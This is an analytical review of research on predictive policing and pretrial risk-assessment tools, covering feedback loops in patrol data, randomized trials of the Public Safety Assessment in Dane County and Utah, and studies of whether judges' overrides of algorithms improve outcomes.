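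In the Bogotá simulation, patrols don't affect crime or reporting, so there is no feedback loop. The simulation shows that forecasts based only on victims' reports can still be badly wrong, and that the errors persist as long as reporting stays unequal.

### Arrests in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles trial offers evidence from actual policing. Officers used either the algorithm's map or an analyst's, chosen at random each day. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) compared arrests on the two kinds of days and found no significant difference in racial make-up (p = 0.70). In Southwest division, for example, Black people accounted for 66% of arrests on analyst days and 67% on algorithm days. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol, but they published the counts, so readers can check the result.

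The table combines the three divisions and covers arrests of Black, Latino and white people. The researchers adjusted the North Hollywood figures because that division had fewer algorithm days.

| Arrests | Analyst days | Algorithm days |
|---|---|---|
| Whole divisions | 5,470 | 5,325 |
| Inside the patrol boxes | 169 | 326 |
| Black people, inside the boxes | 82 | 182 |
| Latino people, inside the boxes | 67 | 112 |
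| White people, inside the boxes | 20 | 32 |

This is good evidence that replacing the analyst's map with the algorithm's did not greatly change who was arrested across a division. But the division-wide comparison is not very sensitive, because at least 94% of arrests took place outside the boxes. Inside the boxes, arrests roughly doubled. The racial make-up of those arrests did not differ significantly either (p = 0.40), but the numbers are small. After allowing for differences between divisions, the Black share of arrests in the boxes was about 6 percentage points higher on algorithm days, with a rough 95% interval from 2 points lower to 13 points higher.

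Brantingham and colleagues attribute the doubling to the algorithm choosing places with more crime. The ratio of arrests to recorded crimes was about the same on algorithm days as on other days in two divisions, and lower in Foothill (8.5% against 14.9%). Their explanation is plausible because the algorithm's map was more accurate. But recorded crime covers every type of offense, including those that officers discover themselves, so extra patrols could have raised both arrests and recorded crime, leaving the ratio unchanged.

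The trial can't show whether the data were already biased, because the analyst and the algorithm both used the same department's records. If those records exaggerated crime in Black neighborhoods, officers could have been sent there under both maps, and the comparison would show no difference. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether arrests in general were biased. They also lacked data on stops and searches that did not end in arrest.

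The trial also could not detect a feedback loop. Officers used either the analyst's map or the algorithm's, chosen at random each day. Crimes they recorded on an algorithm day went into a database that both the analyst and the algorithm could use the next morning, so any feedback would have affected both maps. To isolate the feedback from each method, a department would have to use different methods in different areas and keep their records separate for long enough that the records could diverge.

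### What patrols do to the records

*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) comes closest to measuring feedback in the field. It studies a large US jurisdiction that Jabri agreed not to name. In November 2019, police there added residential and commercial burglary to the crimes that PredPol used for daytime forecasts. The software kept producing the old maps, but officers no longer saw them. Jabri could therefore compare boxes that the old map flagged before the change, when officers were told to patrol them, with similar boxes that it flagged afterward, when officers no longer saw it. The comparison accounted for the new map and each box's recent crime.

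The table gives the effect of sending a box to officers, per 1,000 boxes per shift. The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Type of record | Change | 95% interval | Average in predicted boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious property and violent crime | −2.9 | −5.8 to 0.0 | 9.3 |
| Calls about shots fired | +0.6 | +0.1 to +1.1 | 0.5 |
| Traffic incidents | +0.8 | −0.1 to +1.6 | 1.7 |

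Serious crime fell by about 30%, and Jabri found no sign that it had moved to neighboring boxes. Calls about shots fired rose, either because officers heard gunfire and called it in or because residents were more willing to call with police nearby. The increase in traffic incidents is less certain, but it is plausible because most traffic offenses are recorded only if an officer is there.

So feedback can run in opposite directions for different crimes. PredPol used shots-fired calls in this jurisdiction, so the additional calls would have made it more likely to choose the same boxes again. The fall in serious crime was about five times as large and would have made it less likely to choose them. Traffic incidents were not an input, but adding them would have pushed patrols back toward the same places.

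These estimates indicate the direction of the effects more reliably than their size. The interval for serious crime barely excludes zero, and a second method gave a reduction of 64%. Jabri had no data on where patrol cars went. The study also examines only how patrols affect records, without tracing how the new records affect later maps.

Other field studies support the idea that patrols can reduce recorded serious crime. *Is Crime Displacement Inevitable?* (2025) describes research by the economist Sarit Weisburd, who tracked Dallas patrol cars and found that a 10% drop in police presence led to a 7% rise in crime. In a Pittsburgh trial that Akpinar and colleagues cite, serious violent crime reportedly fell by 24% in long-term predicted hot spots and 34% in temporary ones. Police made only four arrests during 20,000 patrols of these hot spots, so patrols like these add almost no arrests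 to the data.

Deterrence creates a different problem. If patrols prevent burglaries in a neighborhood, recorded crime there falls, and the software may send the patrols elsewhere even though they are working. The burglaries may then return. Akpinar and colleagues point out that a model has to account for deterrence, reporting and patrols together to avoid this mistake.

Jabri's results on race are less reassuring than those from Los Angeles. In the predicted boxes and those around them, patrols changed arrests for serious violent crime differently for Black and white people (p = 0.019), mainly because fewer white people were arrested. Jabri also found weaker evidence that patrols led to more arrests of Black people in traffic incidents. Jabri compared places with and without extra patrols, whereas the Los Angeles researchers compared patrols directed by two different maps. Both results could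 therefore be right if extra patrols affect Black and white people differently whichever map is used.

Lists of people can create a more direct feedback loop. Under the rules of Operation LASER in Los Angeles, police contacts added to a person's points, so a contact that officers made because someone was on the list could help keep that person on it. Nobody has measured how often this happened.

### How much still rests on simulation

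In 2021 The Markup reported that independent studies of predictive policing software were rare because the companies had not released their raw data. Recent research on feedback still relies heavily on made-up crime data or replays of past crime records. *FairSense* (2025) adapts the Bogotá researchers' simulation and adds the assumption that more police in a place will discover more crime there.

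The 2026 paper *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing Systems in Baltimore City* compared predictive policing with ordinary hot spot policing. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate in the simulation, but its bias grew faster in most scenarios. The study also did not find the consistent bias against Black neighborhoods that Lum and Isaac had found in Oakland. A department therefore can't assume that findings from another city will apply to its own data, or that an algorithm that starts out fairer than a hot spot map will stay fairer.

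Researchers are also looking for ways to check police records without a survey in every neighborhood. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) groups areas with similar crime patterns and flags those whose reporting looks different from that of similar areas. This could help a department decide where to investigate, but an unusual pattern doesn't show how much crime is missing from the records or why. If similar areas all have the same gap in their records, the method won't flag any of them.

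## What changed when judges were given risk scores

Judges who receive a risk score change some of their decisions, but studies in Kentucky, Virginia, Wisconsin and Utah have found no clear reduction in crime as a result. The changes depend on how strict the judges already were and what the local rules recommend. In Utah, where judges set cash bail in most cases, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) led them to set it less often. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the PSA made the judge stricter with some defendants and more lenient with others, so the overall rate of cash bail barely changed.

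### A mandatory score in Kentucky

In 2011 Kentucky passed a law that required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail, though judges kept the final say. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Megan Stevenson (2018) studied the law's effects using records of more than a million criminal cases. Judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly. Both changes then faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime increased along with releases. Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention after accounting for different trends across the state's regions.

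This was a comparison over time, not a randomized trial, and the same law also changed drug sentencing, so it is hard to say exactly how much of the initial change came from the scores. But the results give little reason to expect that requiring judges to look at a score will reduce the jail population. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) notes that some judges follow a tool's recommendations most of the time and others only rarely, so a reform that relies on the recommendations may do little.

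Kentucky also tried automatically releasing people arrested for low-level offenses, without asking a judge or requiring bail. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, found that the program reduced their total hours in detention by 43%. Missed court appearances rose by 3.3 percentage points, and rearrests rose by a statistically insignificant 0.7 points. The program covered only minor cases, so its results are not directly comparable with those of the 2011 law, but they support the view that changing a rule does more than giving officials information. The wording of advice can matter too. In other work, Albright found that Kentucky judges responded to a change in recommendations even when the underlying predictions stayed the same.

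### Shorter and longer sentences in Virginia

Virginia began using risk scores at sentencing in the early 2000s to keep many low-risk people convicted of nonviolent felonies out of jail and prison, and to allow longer sentences for high-risk sex offenders. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response to the scores, but with no detectable gain in public safety or reduction in incarceration. The figures below come from an earlier version of the paper (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019).

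To test whether judges used the scores, the researchers compared people just below a cutoff, for whom the guidelines recommend an alternative to incarceration, with similar people just above it (a method called regression discontinuity). People convicted of nonviolent offenses who just qualified for the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Sex offenders who scored just high enough for a longer recommended maximum sentence were 6 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were 34% longer.

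The scores influenced judges, but less than the designers intended. When the tool for nonviolent offenses recommended an alternative to incarceration, judges imposed one in fewer than half of cases.

A comparison at the cutoff cannot show whether the program as a whole reduced incarceration, because judges may have become stricter with people who scored high. To measure the overall effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared people whose offenses made them eligible for a score with people whose offenses did not, before and after the state adopted the tool. For nonviolent offenses, the effect on both incarceration and sentence length was close to zero, and the estimate was precise. Judges had given less jail and prison time to people with low scores and more to people with high scores.

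If the scores had helped judges identify the people most likely to reoffend, this exchange should have reduced crime without increasing the prison population. The researchers found no robust evidence that it did. The tool's influence also seemed to decline over time, which suggests judges did not find it very useful.

Age explains part of the disappointing result. Young people reoffend more often, so the tool gave them high scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. The table shows the estimated change for young defendants relative to older ones.

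| Change for young defendants relative to older ones | What happened | If judges had always followed the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of incarceration | +4 percentage points | +15 percentage points |
| Sentence length | +12% | +53% |

Judges therefore prevented most of the increase that the tool would have caused. Stevenson and Doleac argue that earlier researchers may have mistaken choices like these for prediction errors. A judge who gives a 19-year-old a short sentence may know that the risk is high but think a teenager is less to blame. In that case, a more accurate score wouldn't change the sentence. Simulations that assume judges care only about risk will therefore exaggerate what a tool can achieve.

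The departures also correlated with race, which is harder to defend. Judges were more likely to be lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same scores. Statewide, the researchers found no effect on racial disparities in sentencing, although they could not rule out a moderate increase in sentence length for Black defendants. Disparities grew in the courts where the tool had the most influence, partly because Black defendants had higher scores on average and partly because judges treated Black and white defendants with the same score differently.

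Stevenson and Doleac considered two other reasons why crime didn't fall. One was that incarceration might make high-risk people more likely to reoffend later, but they found that incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing. The other was that the risk scores might predict reoffending poorly. Even a model they built under ideal conditions explained less than 3% of the variation in who reoffended. That model could still sort many people by risk, but it's unclear how much judges would have learned from it.

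Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that in the published paper's simulation, if judges had always followed the tool, there would have been less incarceration and shorter sentences, but slightly more reoffending. The drop in incarceration would have served the state's aim of sending fewer low-risk people to prison. However, the simulation assumes that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. This may be wrong if judges had good reasons for imprisoning them.

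The state adopted the risk tool for sex offenders partly to punish them more severely, and the tool could only raise the maximum recommended sentence. Yet incarceration rates and sentence lengths for sex offenders fell overall after it was introduced. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have protected judges from criticism if they were lenient.

### What the judge did with the PSA in Dane County

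The Dane County trial provides better evidence about a score's effect on decisions, because chance determined whether the judge received it. The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Court staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave the printout to the judge, prosecutor and defense lawyer in only about half. The judge was a court commissioner who chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which allows a defendant to leave jail on a signed promise to return.

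Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, published the counts needed to see how often the judge agreed with the PSA's recommendation. They used interim data covering 1,891 people's first arrests in the study. (The paper also compares the accuracy of the PSA and the judge, which is a separate question from what changed when the judge saw the score.)

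| Recommendation and decision | Judge without the PSA | Judge with the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Both signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Both cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| PSA cash bail, judge signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| PSA signature bond, judge cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| **Total** | 943 | 948 |
| **Agreement** | 69.9% | 75.5% |

The judge made the recommended decision in 659 of 943 cases without the PSA printout and in 716 of 948 cases with it. Agreement rose by 5.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 10 points, so most of the agreement had nothing to do with seeing the score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write in their review that judges who had the PSA followed it 70% of the time, but that was the agreement rate when the judge did not have it.

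The same counts show why the overall rate of cash bail hardly changed. Seeing the printout raised the judge's use of cash bail from 43% to 52% when the PSA recommended it, and raised the use of signature bonds from 85% to 89% when the PSA recommended those. These changes nearly canceled out, so the judge set cash bail in 25.2% of cases without the PSA and 25.6% with it.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results, which show the same pattern. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new criminal activity, the share given signature bonds fell from 58% to 45% when the judge had the PSA. Most of them received bail of $500 or less instead.

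Some of this influence may have come from the printout's layout rather than the scores. Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020) found in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* that 15% fewer people with a violence flag received signature bonds when the commissioner acting as judge had the printout. But the commissioner had said he paid little attention to the flag. The printout also set out each person's criminal history more clearly than the usual papers did, which may have been enough to make him stricter, and the trial can't separate this effect from that of the scores.

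The design could also have understated the PSA's influence. The same judge decided cases with and without the printout, so anything the judge learned from the printouts may have carried over to the other cases and made the two groups more alike.

### Whether bail became more consistent

Greiner and colleagues also reported that the PSA made bail amounts much more uniform. In the first year's data, covering 2,262 cases, the variance of bail amounts was about half as large with the PSA. This would be an important benefit, because inconsistency between similar cases is one of the main arguments for using an algorithm.

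The finding that bail amounts varied less with the PSA is fragile, because bail ranged from nothing to $1 million and variance is very sensitive to a few large values. The standard deviations were $42,767 with the PSA and $59,787 without it, in groups of 1,131. Two more bails of $1 million in the group without the PSA would be enough to produce the entire difference. The researchers' statistical test also assumes that bail amounts roughly follow a bell curve, which is far from true when most defendants owe nothing. A better test would measure how differently the judge treated people with similar records.

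The PSA may have affected men and women differently. In the interim data published by Imai and colleagues, women received signature bonds in 84% of cases with the PSA and 79% without it, while men received them in 72% with it and 74% without. The data covered only 400 women, however, so the difference among them could easily be due to chance. The final report found no change in its measures of racial fairness.

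### Why outcomes in Dane County did not change

After two years of follow-up, 28% of the PSA cases had a new offense recorded before the case ended, compared with 27% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant. The differences in new violent offenses, missed court dates and days in jail before trial were not significant either.

The PSA trial makes a large effect on crime unlikely, but a rise or fall of one percentage point would be hard to detect, so Danser and colleagues go too far in concluding that the PSA "simply had no effect". If cases kept arriving at the first year's rate, the full trial included about 5,700, which would give a margin of error of about 2.3 percentage points for new offenses. The interim estimate for time in jail was especially uncertain, with an interval from 10.5 fewer days per case to 2.9 more.

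Poor implementation is an unlikely explanation. Greiner and colleagues describe knowledgeable trainers, well-prepared staff and careful randomization, and they note that their experience in other counties was quite different. They suspect instead that the PSA predicted poorly in Dane County and that bail deterred few people.

The evidence that the scores predicted poorly is that people with high scores for failure to appear missed court only modestly more often than people with low scores. This comparison includes everyone who spent at least one day out of jail. But people with high scores received cash bail more often, so they may have spent longer in jail and had fewer chances to miss a hearing. That could make the score look less predictive than it was.

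The evaluators' other, more important explanation is that the type of bail changes how few arrestees behave. They estimate that only about 5% would get into trouble with a signature bond but not with cash bail, and that the other 95% would behave the same way under either decision. Nobody can observe one person under both decisions, so the estimate depends on statistical assumptions, and the evaluators present it as a best guess.

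If it is even roughly right, the trial had almost no chance of finding a reduction in crime. Seeing the PSA brought an extra 5.6% of decisions into line with the recommendation. If 5% of the people affected would respond to bail, the change would matter to the behavior of:

0.056 × 0.05 = 0.0028

or about 3 people in every 1,000. Even if every one of those decisions had prevented an offense, the share of cases with a new offense would have fallen by only 0.28 percentage points. A trial would need almost 400,000 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that. The real benefit would probably be smaller still, because some of the changes replaced cash bail with a signature bond and so could not have prevented anything by deterrence.

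This calculation assumes that the changed decisions fell on a typical mix of arrestees. A score that identified the people who respond to bail would do much better, and could in principle prevent misconduct by up to one arrestee in 20. The PSA's developers did not design it to identify those people.

### More release without bail in Utah

In Utah, judges made their first bail decision by reading a file, without a hearing or any input from the defendant or lawyers on either side. The file contained the charges and a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, and judges could look up the person's criminal history online. Imai and colleagues randomly assigned defendants in four counties so that judges saw the PSA for about half of them. Defendants who were arrested again stayed in the same group, but the analysis covers only the 9,855 first arrests.

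Judges in Utah were much stricter than the judge in Dane County, and also stricter than the PSA. The following figures are calculated from both trials' published tables, using interim data for Dane County.

| | Dane County without PSA | Dane County with PSA | Utah without PSA | Utah with PSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that matched the recommendation | 70% | 76% | 42% | 48% |
| Defendants released without cash bail | 75% | 74% | 18% | 24% |
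| Defendants with a new offense recorded | 28% | 27% | 16% | 17% |

Judges' agreement with the PSA rose by about 6 percentage points in both places, from very different starting points. In Utah, most disagreements were cases in which the PSA recommended release and the judge set bail, so seeing the PSA led judges to release more people without bail. The increase of 5.3 percentage points (95% interval about 3.7 to 6.9) is unlikely to be due to chance. When the PSA recommended release, judges who saw it agreed in 28% of cases, compared with 20% for judges who did not. Judges who saw it still set cash bail in most of these cases.

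The trial found no detectable effect on new offenses. The share of defendants with a new offense was 0.8 percentage points higher with the PSA, but the 95% interval runs from 0.6 points lower to 2.3 points higher, so an increase of much more than two points is unlikely.

The Utah data also suggest that the PSA had some ability to sort people by risk. Among defendants whose judges did not see it, 13% of those it recommended for release had a new offense, compared with 22% of the rest. The judges' own decisions could have affected these rates, but the gap shows that poor prediction in one county doesn't mean the PSA predicts poorly everywhere.

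Utah State Courts' *Utah Public Safety Assessment Frequently Asked Questions* set a sensible standard for success in the planned trial. The PSA should reduce at least one of missed court dates, new crime, new violent crime or days in jail, without increasing any of the others. The change in bail decisions doesn't show whether the PSA met that standard, because some defendants pay bail quickly and a later hearing can change the first decision. The published analysis reports judges' decisions but not the effect on how many days people spent in jail.

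### High risk and benefit from bail

Imai and colleagues use the trial to develop an alternative to risk scores, which they call triage scores. A triage score estimates what would happen to a person under each possible decision, which lets a court distinguish four types of defendant: "safe" (no rearrest either way), "backlash" (rearrest only with bail), "preventable" (rearrest only without bail) and "hopeless" (rearrest either way).

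To see how much the distinction can matter, consider two defendants with these made-up probabilities:

| | First defendant | Second defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 55% | 55% |
| Backlash | 5% | 5% |
| Preventable | 5% | 35% |
| Hopeless | 35% | 5% |
| **Chance of rearrest without bail** | 40% | 40% |
| **Chance of rearrest with bail** | 40% | 10% |

Suppose two defendants each have a 40% chance of rearrest if the judge releases them without bail. A risk score would rank them equally, but bail would not reduce the first defendant's chance of rearrest and would cut the second's to 10%.

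To choose between the decisions, a court also has to decide how bad each result is. Suppose a rearrest has a cost of 1 and setting bail has a cost of 0.2, which includes the harm to the defendant. Releasing either person has an expected cost of 0.40. Setting bail has an expected cost of 0.2 + 0.40 = 0.60 for the first defendant and 0.2 + 0.10 = 0.30 for the second. The court should release the first and set bail for the second. In general, with these costs, bail is worthwhile when

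P(preventable) − P(backlash) > cost of bail

where P is the probability that the person belongs to each group. A conventional risk score leads to a different rule. Imai and colleagues show that relying on one amounts to ignoring any crime that happens after the judge sets bail. The court would then compare the 40% risk with the 0.2 cost and set bail for both.

Their framework can also include regret. For example, a court might rate a decision lower if it imposed unnecessary bail on a safe defendant, even though the outcome looks like a success because the person stays out of trouble.

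Nobody can tell which group a particular person belongs to. If a judge sets bail and the person is not rearrested, the bail may have prevented a crime or burdened someone who would not have committed one. But the rule above depends only on the difference between the two groups' probabilities, which equals the chance of rearrest without bail minus the chance with it. Researchers can estimate that difference by comparing similar people who received different decisions, provided they know everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome.

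This condition is rarely plausible, but Utah comes unusually close to meeting it because the researchers had the same files as the judges. They used an open-source large language model to turn the officers' written accounts into data for the comparison. The approach could still fail if the model missed something important in the text, or if judges knew something about a defendant that was not in the file.

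Imai and colleagues show how conclusions about the PSA depend on how much weight a court gives to different harms, but they do not provide a triage score that a court could start using. The more weight a court gives to the harm of cash bail, the more likely the analysis is to favor giving judges the PSA, because in Utah the PSA led to less bail. With other weightings, the analysis favors withholding it or gives no clear answer. Even with more accurate predictions, the court would still have to choose the weights based on its values.

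### Reform packages in North Carolina and New Jersey

The PSA's supporters can point to places where release increased much more than in these trials. Officials in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, and in New Jersey adopted the PSA as part of wider reforms, which the research organization MDRC evaluated in 2019. In Mecklenburg County, courts used money bail less and released more people, with no detectable increase in missed court dates or new charges. New Jersey almost eliminated money bail, and its jail population fell sharply.

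These results are good evidence that courts can detain fewer people, but weak evidence about how much the risk score contributed. New Jersey's reform, which took effect in 2017, also allowed judges to hold dangerous defendants without bail, set deadlines for bringing detained people to trial and created a service to supervise people after release. Some of the decline in the jail population came before the law took effect. In Mecklenburg County, officials replaced an earlier risk tool with the PSA and changed other bail policies at the same time. An evaluation that compares the old system with the new one measures the combined effect of all these changes.

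To isolate the score's effect, a state would have to make the other changes everywhere but give judges the PSA in only some cases. Neither place did this. The score might have given officials the confidence to release more people, or the new rules might have produced the same results without it.

The same problem makes larger collections of studies difficult to interpret. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies by Viljoen and colleagues, in which risk tools were associated with lower odds of incarceration (odds ratio 0.63) and reoffending (odds ratio 0.85). In a court that jails 40% of defendants, an odds ratio of 0.63 would mean jailing about 30%, a substantial change, although the review calls both reductions small. The results still call for caution because more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and Viljoen and colleagues rated the strength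 of the evidence as low.

### What a modest effect is worth

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions, which fairly summarizes the studies that best isolate the score's effect. However, they did not search the literature systematically, and their review covers only one randomized trial of a modern risk score, the one in Dane County. Utah's results partly fit their conclusion. On average, about 95 out of 100 defendants got the same kind of decision, but release without bail rose from 18% to 24%, an increase of more than a quarter.

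The modest effects aren't surprising. Advancing Pretrial's *Pretrial Assessment Tools* (2023) acknowledges that the tools generally rely on facts judges often already consider, such as age, past convictions and missed court dates. A score can make those facts easier to use, but it may add little to what an experienced judge already knows.

Still, a small shift toward release could be worthwhile, because court staff can produce the PSA cheaply from existing records. If Utah's result held for 10,000 similar defendants, about 530 more people would avoid cash bail. The estimated increase in new offenses would affect about 80 people, although the true number could be zero or as high as 230.

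Whether that is a good exchange depends on how a court values the two outcomes. The central estimates imply six to seven additional releases without bail for each additional person who reoffends. The PSA would then be worthwhile if sparing one person cash bail were worth more than about one-sixth as much as preventing one person from reoffending. If 230 more people reoffended, that threshold would rise to a little over two-fifths. Someone who believes that even a few days in jail can make a person lose a job or a home might accept either exchange, while someone worried mainly about violent crime would want to know which offenses made up the increase.

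The case is weaker if people who avoid cash bail do not spend less time in jail. It also depends on the score moving judges toward release, which it did not do on balance in Dane County, where the PSA recommended cash bail more often than the judge set it. Before adopting a tool, a court can check for this by comparing the tool's proposed recommendations with its judges' decisions in past cases. If the recommendations are stricter, a reform meant to reduce detention could increase it.

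## Whether overriding the algorithm makes decisions better or worse

Human review improves on a tool only if the reviewer corrects more mistakes than they add. Suppose a tool is wrong in a share e of cases. The reviewer corrects a share h of those errors but also spoils a share f of the tool's correct calls. Review then reduces the number of errors only if

e × h > (1 − e) × f

If a tool is wrong in 20% of 1,000 cases (e = 0.2), a reviewer who catches 60% of the errors (h = 0.6) corrects 120 decisions. But if the reviewer also wrongly rejects 15% of the 800 correct calls (f = 0.15), another 120 decisions become wrong, and the total number of errors stays the same. A court that looked only at the tool's mistakes would miss these new errors and think the reviewer was doing well.

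The condition becomes harder to meet as the tool improves. If the tool's error rate e is 0.2, the reviewer must be more than four times as likely to reject a wrong call as a right one, and if e is 0.1, more than nine times as likely. When there are only two possible decisions, the condition is met exactly when more than half of overrides are right.

However, some errors do more harm than others, so counting them is not enough. The 120 corrections might all spare people a needless stay in jail, while the 120 spoiled calls might all release people who then miss court or commit a crime. The number of errors would be the same with or without review, but most people would prefer one outcome to the other.

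The evidence from real courts seems to conflict, largely because only one of two studies compared judges and the tool at the same release rate. That study, in a large mid-Atlantic city, found that about 90% of judges did worse than the tool they were overriding. In Dane County, the other study found that the PSA did worse than the judge.

### Estimating what detained people would have done

Researchers can't count e, h and f directly from court records because of selective labels. If a judge detains someone the tool recommended releasing, nobody finds out whether the judge or the tool was right.

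The usual solution relies on courts that assign cases to judges more or less at random. Suppose a strict judge and a lenient judge each receive 1,000 similar defendants:

| | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 900 | 800 |
| Released, then missed court or arrested again | 99 (11%) | 80 (10%) |
| Detained | 100 | 200 |

Cases were assigned to the judges at random, so the two groups should contain about the same number of people who would commit pretrial misconduct if released. That number is at least 99, because 99 of the people the lenient judge released committed misconduct. It is at most 199, because the lenient judge detained only 100 others. Of the people the strict judge released, 80 committed misconduct, so between 19 and 119 of that judge's 200 detainees would have done so if released.

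Researchers can get a single estimate by extending the trend in misconduct. It rose from 10% to 11% as the release rate rose from 80% to 90%, which suggests that it would reach 12%, or 120 people, if a judge released everyone. About 40 of the strict judge's detainees, or 20%, would then have committed misconduct. This estimate is more informative than a range of 19 to 119, but it could be wrong if the trend doesn't continue. Researchers have to guess less when the most lenient judges release nearly everyone.

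Many studies that use this design also assume that strict and lenient judges agree about who is riskiest and differ only in how much risk they accept. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu warn that ignoring differences in skill can produce highly misleading results. This is a serious problem for research on overrides, because the purpose of that research is to measure judges' skill.

Judges' other goals also complicate matters, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that this problem is smaller where the law lets judges consider only the risk of misconduct, as bail laws often do.

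### Judges and algorithms in New York

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used differences in leniency among New York City judges to simulate what would happen if courts followed a machine learning model. In the simulation, crime could fall by up to 24.7% with no more people in jail, or detention could fall by up to 41.9% with no more crime. "Crime" here mainly means missed court dates, so the first figure does not mean a quarter fewer robberies and assaults.

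In the study, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe it, the additional people whom strict judges detained came from across the whole range of predicted risk. If these judges simply had a lower tolerance for risk, they would have detained the same people as lenient judges and then the next riskiest. Judges also relied too heavily on the current charge. They tended to release high-risk people who faced minor charges, and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious.

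Even a model trained to copy the judges' decisions did better than the judges. Such a model captures a judge's usual habits but leaves out the variation from case to case. If that variation reflected useful facts about the defendants, removing it should have made the decisions worse.

A judge could still object that researchers don't know what the court was trying to achieve. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) addresses this objection by testing whether any consistent attitude to risk could explain a judge's choices. Suppose a judge released a group of people of whom 40% missed court, and detained another group of whom at most 15% would have missed it. No consistent attitude to risk explains both choices, because the judge would have to accept a 40% risk and reject a 15% one. Extra information from the courtroom can't explain them either, since these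 are the rates among the people the judge actually released and detained.

*Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) applied the test to the 25 busiest judges in the same data, who had each heard at least 5,000 cases. At least 20% of them, or five judges, made systematic mistakes about who would miss court. Counting new arrests as well as missed court dates raised the figure to at least 64%, or 16 judges.

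These are minimums, because the test detects only clear contradictions and a judge who passes may still predict badly. But a judge who fails may have had a legitimate reason that the researchers didn't allow for. They allowed for judges treating people differently by race, by race and age, or by race and whether the charge was a felony. If a judge was lenient toward people in difficult family circumstances, and those people were also more likely to miss court, the test could count that leniency as a prediction error.

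The judges who failed didn't distinguish enough between low-risk and high-risk people. Their clearest mistakes all involved defendants in the lowest or highest fifth of predicted risk, and most involved Black defendants. The researchers detected no mistakes in the middle of the range. This suggests that a tool would help most where its prediction is most extreme, rather than in close calls.

This doesn't mean courts should let a formula decide every case. Under most assumptions about how bad needless detention is, replacing the judges who made mistakes with a statistical rule improved results in a worst-case comparison. But when needless detention was rated between 0.3 and 0.8 on the researchers' scale, the rule did no better than those judges or did worse. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Rambachan found clearer gains from using the rule only where judges made systematic mistakes than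 from using it for everyone.

All of this research compares the algorithm with judges who decided without it. It shows that judges have room to improve, but not what they do when given a recommendation. The data also end in 2013, before New York changed its bail laws.

### How judges' overrides compared with the tool

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied overrides directly, using 37,855 cases and 62 judges in the mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's tool, a points system much like the PSA, recommended detention only for people with the highest score for new criminal activity, about 16% of cases. Judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of the recommendations to release.

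The researchers compared each judge with the tool at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated what would have happened if the court had released the 80% with the lowest scores. This separates skill from leniency, because a judge who ranked people exactly as the tool did but released more of them would get the same result as the tool.

If the release rate is held fixed, each override that releases a defendant must be matched by one that detains another. For example, a judge and the tool might each release 80 of 100 defendants but disagree about 20 people. The judge releases ten whom the tool would detain, and detains ten whom the tool would release. If three of the first ten commit misconduct and only two of the second ten would have, the judge's overrides add one case of misconduct. They also add one needless detention, because of these 20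 people, the judge detains eight who would have behaved and the tool would have detained only seven.

Most judges' swaps made things worse:

| Who chooses which defendants to release | Misconduct among released people |
|---|---|
| Judges, free to override the tool | 15.9% |
| Chance | 14.7% |
| The tool, at the judges' release rates | about 13.5% |

The difference of 2.4 percentage points between judges and the tool has a 95% interval of roughly 1.4 to 3.4 points. If judges release 830 of 1,000 defendants, this difference means that about 20 more people commit misconduct and about 20 more people are jailed who would not have committed any.

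An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the tool (standard error 6 points), and 69% did worse than they would have by choosing at random (standard error 14 points). Angelova and colleagues report the same 90% in the version for the *Review of Economic Studies* and again conclude that most overrides were no better than random.

The comparison with chance is more surprising than the finding that most judges did worse than the tool, but it is less certain. The 95% interval for the 69% figure runs from about 42% to 97%. For judges to do worse than chance overall, the people they detained must have been safer than the people they released. The averages imply that only about 9% of detainees would have committed misconduct if released, but this depends on the estimate of 14.7% for all defendants, which has a margin of error of about two points. If the true figure were 16%, the judges as a group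 would have done about as well as chance.

The finding also held in several checks. When the researchers extended the trend only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about everyone else, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the tool. The results were similar when serious crimes counted for more and when the researchers counted only missed court dates, a useful check because arrests partly reflect where police patrol. Without the random assignment of cases, however, the data would have shown only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse.

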